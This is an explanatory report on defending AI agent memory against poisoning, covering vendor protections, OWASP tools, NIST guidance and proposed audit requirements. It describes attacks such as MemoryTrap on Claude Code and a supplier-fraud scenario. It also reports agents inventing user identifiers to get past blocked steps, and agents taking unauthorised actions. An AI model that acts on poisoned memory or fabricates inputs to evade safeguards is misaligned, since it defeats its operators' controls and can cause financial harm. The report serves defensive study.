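Blocking bad actions may also leave the task unfinished. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service tasks in which a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often invented user identifiers to get past a blocked step, then got stuck when the system blocked those too. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its finding as very low.

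Agent-C, a different design, avoided much of this problem by steering the model to a permitted tool call as it wrote. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Agent-C enforces only the rules it is given, so it would not detect a false account number that those rules allow.

### Combining the approaches

OpenAI uses several layers of protection and has begun to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument can draw on tests, monitoring and restrictions without proving that every execution is safe.

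The layers add more protection when they fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss only 0.1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same actions. In the supplier fraud, the layers could fail together if a clerk copied the false account number into the supplier register, because the monitor and the payment rule would then both accept it.

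## What companies and standards bodies provide, and what is missing

A company that buys its purchasing assistant ready-made usually can't add origin labels or a confirmation gate itself. It depends on the vendor's built-in protections and on whatever evidence exists that they work.

### What vendors describe

In June 2026, Microsoft described how it protects the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Classifiers check each new memory for injected instructions and remove them before the memory is stored. Copilot is also designed to run Task Adherence, a check for tool calls that don't match what the user wanted, on every explicit memory write. Stored memories fall under the same encryption and compliance rules as other mailbox data. An organisation's audit log records each memory update in a field called MemoryUpdated, which security staff can search and build alerts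 on.

After the supplier fraud, this log could help investigators find out when the account number entered memory. Microsoft aims for a complete trail from the source text to the memory and then to the later conversations it influenced, but it describes only the record of the change as available today. Microsoft gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The classifiers look for hostile instructions, so a plain statement that a supplier has a new bank account might get past them.

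Microsoft also sets out five design principles. For example, software outside the model should control access to memory, and the system should check a memory again for relevance, age and tampering before using it. Microsoft presents these principles as the direction of its work, so they aren't evidence that Copilot already works this way.

*Secure agent memory and state*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives customers a five-level scale for grading their own systems.

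| Level | What the agent's memory looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Agents, users and sessions share one unencrypted store, and nothing checks what they write |
| 2. Emerging | Each user or session has a separate, encrypted store. Software checks the format and length of entries, but people find most problems afterwards |
| 3. Defined | The system separates users and sessions automatically, filters personal data, and checks important outputs against their sources before storing them |
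| 4. Proactive | The system verifies an authentication code at every read. Tool outputs and messages from other agents pass through the same checks as user input |
| 5. Optimized | Staff regularly simulate poisoning attacks, and alarms trigger containment automatically |

The scale helps find omissions. AWS warns, for example, that companies often validate only what arrives through the public interface, so tool outputs and merged memories go unchecked. But no level sets a maximum attack success rate, and a company at level 4 could still pay the thief. The false supplier note would have a valid authentication code, and it would pass a check against its source because it matches the email. The simulated attacks at level 5 are more likely to expose the problem.

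OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let users of their assistants look through saved memories, delete them or turn memory off. In the supplier fraud, this would help only if an employee happened to read the notes during those three weeks and recognised the new account number as wrong.

### OWASP's category and its software

Outside researchers have attacked some of these products, including ChatGPT and Claude in *Hidden in Memory*. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, Cisco's attack on Claude Code. A developer copied a code repository, Claude Code noticed that some software packages were missing, and the developer let it install them. Malicious content then reached the agent's memory, its system prompt, and its hooks, which are scripts that can run during every interaction. It affected later sessions in other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic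 responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. As described, this change reduces the authority of a poisoned memory but doesn't stop a package from writing one.

OWASP is an open-source security community known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP (2025) drew on input from more than 100 contributors for its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which lists memory poisoning as ASI06. The entry gives developers and auditors a shared name for the problem, and OWASP has also published free software to address it.

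Agent Memory Guard is software that screens every read and write between an agent and its memory store. According to OWASP, operators can declare some fields immutable, and the software compares the current hashes of those fields with saved ones. Other detectors look for injection phrases, passwords, personal data, changes to protected fields and entries of unusual size. A policy file determines whether the software allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks an entry.

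Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports results from the project's own benchmark of 40 attacks and 15 harmless entries. The software caught 37 attacks, raised no false alarms and took a median of 59 microseconds. Two of the three missed attacks were access tokens slightly too long for the pattern to match, and the third was a large file just under the size limit.

Fifteen harmless entries are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 18% of harmless entries would still pass such a test without a false alarm about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The benchmark's four types of attack were injection, changes to protected fields, leaks of sensitive data and oversized entries. It had no category for plain false statements. The project had not yet tested the software against attackers who had read its published rules. A later release added a trained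 injection detector, which these figures don't cover.

Protected fields could protect the purchasing company better if the assistant had to keep each supplier's account number in one. The policy could then block every change except those made by employees. This would fail if the assistant could also save the number in a free-text note and use it from there.

### Official standards

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure agents and assess their security, as FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which began a month later, promotes industry-led standards and open protocols. By December, NIST had published two sets of guidance for agents, and neither is a test of agent memory.

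CAISI (apparently now renamed CAISSI) published the first in October with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It contains ten voluntary practices for handling "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's restrictions. Its main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the definition treats an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed. The definition therefore excludes a poisoned memory that carries an attacker's command. It also excludes the supplier fraud, because an employee asked for the payment.

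The second set contains ten principles for agent identity and authorisation. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, minimal and temporary access, and a tamper-evident record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide. In the supplier fraud, such a record would prove that the assistant made the payment, but it would show the reason only if it also identified the memory entry the assistant had used.

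MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists poisoning an agent's memory as a technique. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Neither gives a buyer a way to compare the memory of two products.

The EU's AI Act goes further on records, with Article 12 requiring high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 12 specifies the purpose of the logs but not their format, so it is unclear whether they must identify the memory behind a decision. A purchasing assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

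### Verifiable Memory Governance

Lin and colleagues propose Verifiable Memory Governance, a set of requirements that could become a test. They expanded the set in November 2026. The tester first declares which stores, summaries, logs and backups belong to the memory, and which policies apply. The memory at time *t* is Mₜ, and each entry *m* has a source, src(*m*), and a set of principals who may currently read it, scope(*m*).

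| Requirement | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | For every *m* in Mₜ: src(*m*) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(*m*), *m*, *t*ᵥᵥ) = 1 | Every entry has an authenticated source, which the policy allowed to write it at the time |
| Provenance visibility | For every *m* in Mₜ: Queryable(*m*) and LineageComplete(*m*) | An auditor can trace every entry to its original sources, through all summaries and mergers |
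| Principal-scoped retrieval | For every *q* and π: R(*q*, π, Mₜ) ⊆ { *m* in Mₜ : π ∈ scope(*m*) } | A search returns only entries that the person or agent asking may read |
| Rollbackability | For every permitted *t*₀: L(rollback(Mₜ, *t*₀)) = Pₜ(L(M₀)) | Restoring an earlier state brings it back, minus anything since deleted or restricted |
| Verified forgetting | For every deleted *X*: Pr[Exposeₓ(*q*, Fₓ(Mₜ)) = 1] ≤ ε | After a deletion, a test question exposes the deleted information with a probability of at most ε |

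Here ⊥ means no source is recorded, auth is the permission check, and *t*ᵥᵥ is the time of writing. R(*q*, π, Mₜ) is what the search returns when principal π asks question *q*. M₀ is the memory at the earlier time *t*₀, L selects the live memory that the agent uses, and Pₜ applies the current deletions and access rules. Fₓ is the operation that deletes *X*, and Exposeₓ equals 1 if the tester can reconstruct *X* from the result.

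The rollback requirement addresses the conflict over Ana's sick leave. If the company restores a snapshot from before the fraudulent email, her deleted message must stay deleted. The retrieval requirement covers only individual entries, so summaries still need a separate release check.

The forgetting bound depends on which questions are asked. The tester must fix ε in advance and draw *q* from a declared set of direct, reworded and indirect questions. If ε is 1%, the tester needs about 300 clean results from independent questions for each deleted item to support the claim with 95% confidence. Even then, the claim covers only questions of the declared kind. No finite number of questions could establish ε = 0.

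Lin and colleagues also require a tester who fails to recover a secret to show, with a control, that the agent once held it. Comparing the agent with one that never saw the secret measures how much having seen it adds to the risk of disclosure, but doesn't replace the bound. If both agents reveal a door code in 30% of attempts because it is easy to guess, the difference is zero, but the agent still reveals the code 30% of the time.

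An agent that remembers nothing could meet most of these requirements without effort. Lin and colleagues therefore add a usefulness condition:

U ≥ *u*ₘᵢₙ > U∅,

where U is the agent's score on permitted tasks that need memory, U∅ is its score with the relevant memory switched off, and *u*ₘᵢₙ is a minimum set before the test. If the purchasing assistant completes 40% of such tasks without memory, for example, the minimum might be 70%. An assistant that scored 65% would fail, however well it protected its entries.

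An assistant could meet all six conditions and still pay the thief. If company policy lets it save notes from supplier emails, it is authorised to write the false note, the note's provenance is complete and the employee may read it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that acting on a stored value requires further checks of its factual basis and of the permission to act, and they point to mechanisms such as TMA-NM and PerMIT for those checks.

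Seven of the survey's eight authors work for the memory vendor MemTensor, and some of them also helped write the paper on MemOS, one of the survey's two example systems. The survey compares the published descriptions of MemOS and Mem0 with its requirements and finds that the MemOS descriptions cover more of them. It does not test either system, and notes that a test would require hostile updates and checks on every derived copy. The requirements are public and fairly precise, so someone without an interest in the result could run the test.

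### What is missing

Two vendors could both claim to meet Lin and colleagues' requirements after choosing different boundaries, questions and values of ε. Buyers need an agreed test that sets these choices for every vendor, but none exists yet. The closest attempt is *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a first draft from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose contributors come mainly from security companies and testing laboratories. Under the draft, testers of memory attacks should confirm both that the agent stored the hostile content and that the content took effect later.

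AMTSO could supply the test procedure, and NIST could help with the test cases. In July 2026, NIST started a testbed that evaluates models on data kept from their developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Keeping the memory attacks hidden from vendors would make it harder for them to tune their products to the test. A company can already check its own system with OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, which turns known attacks into tests that run again after each change to the model, the prompts or the memory. These tests detect when a protection has stopped working, but they don't rank products.

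**Attack rates with a common denominator.** Published success rates for attacks on memory count different things, and rates for defences have a similar problem because the model itself refuses some attacks. AMTSO counts a case only if the attack works without the security product, and doesn't credit the product with the model's refusals. The difference can be large, as two invented products show:

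| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Refused by the model alone | 40 | 90 |
| Stopped by the product | 54 | 4 |
| Successful | 6 | 6 |
| Attacks that failed, out of all attempts | 94% | 94% |
| Attacks stopped, out of those the model did not refuse | 90% | 40% |

Researchers could solve much of this problem themselves by publishing the number of attempts, writes, retrievals and harmful actions. Journals and conferences could require those counts.

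Ravindran's export format can carry a note's provenance to a new assistant, but the new assistant also needs rules for what each label permits. Existing systems label memory differently: MemLineage has four levels of trust, TMA-NM has four kinds of origin, and PerMIT divides memory into trusted and untrusted. TMA-NM also has a separate category for notes the agent wrote itself, which PerMIT lacks. The new assistant could safely treat every note with an unfamiliar label as untrusted, but employees might then have to approve hundreds of supplier accounts again after a change of vendor.

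The web standards body W3C published PROV, a general format for provenance, in 2013. PROV can describe how one record derives from another, but not which origins may direct a payment. Memory vendors would have to agree on how to express that, perhaps through NIST's initiative, and the receiving company should still make its own decision. Lin and colleagues describe a system from the memory company Zep in which a procedure that moves to another part of the organisation has to pass that part's admission checks. The checks are needed because the reason an agent learned a procedure doesn't establish who else may run it.

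**End-to-end delay.** Dantas and colleagues' survey of agent verification found that only one of six enforcement systems, AgentSpec, gave its overhead in milliseconds. None of the 38 studies measured how enforcement affects the time a whole task takes. The speed of a single check can be a misleading guide to that effect. A thousand checks by Agent Memory Guard, at 59 microseconds each, take about 0.06 seconds, while one phone call to a supplier takes minutes.

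Vendors and testing laboratories could supply these figures fairly easily. AMTSO suggests timing the same workflow with the product off, in monitoring mode and in blocking mode. It also recommends reporting human approvals separately from automatic blocking, and saying whether the approval request gives a reasonable person enough information to decide.

**Data on real incidents.** Microsoft's production traffic didn't show how many attempts to plant recommendations took effect. To measure that, a vendor would have to link the source text to the memory write and the later action. Microsoft is working towards a record of this kind. Microsoft and other large vendors could then publish how many attempts they see, how many reach memory and how many cause harm.

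Government reporting won't fill this gap soon. The October practices call for organisations to voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But the practices define incidents in a way that leaves out most memory poisoning, and even the incidents they cover are hard to count. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, while his own tally is over 80. He sells related services and his count is informal, but such a large difference suggests that public disclosures are a poor basis for estimating how often attacks succeed.

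**Independent audits.** Most outside evidence comes from researchers who attack a product or test an open-source memory system. They can show that a protection fails, but they rarely see a vendor's write logs, backups or deletion keys. An auditor with that access could compare an entry's recorded sources with the text the model actually read, or search old backups for deleted messages. The October practices recommend independent external auditors, but for controls and monitoring during training and evaluation. Large customers could make auditors' access to an assistant's memory a condition of purchase, and testing laboratories could do the audits. The auditor should not sell memory products itself.

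### The case for waiting

AMTSO thinks memory tests will probably depend on the environment, and suggests treating them as supplementary until its members agree on a common baseline. In its view, attacks that spread between agents and failures during long autonomous tasks need more pilot testing before anyone sets a scoring rule. AMTSO also warns against attack collections that suit one vendor's architecture or one model. For instance, a product could score well on a test designed for text notes while carrying the same false account number in cached model state.

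These are good reasons to delay a single score or a certificate, which buyers might trust more than it deserves, but they apply much less to reporting test details. AMTSO's draft asks testers to disclose the product's configuration, the origin of the test cases, the results for each category and the false alarms. Vendors could publish the same details about their own tests now.
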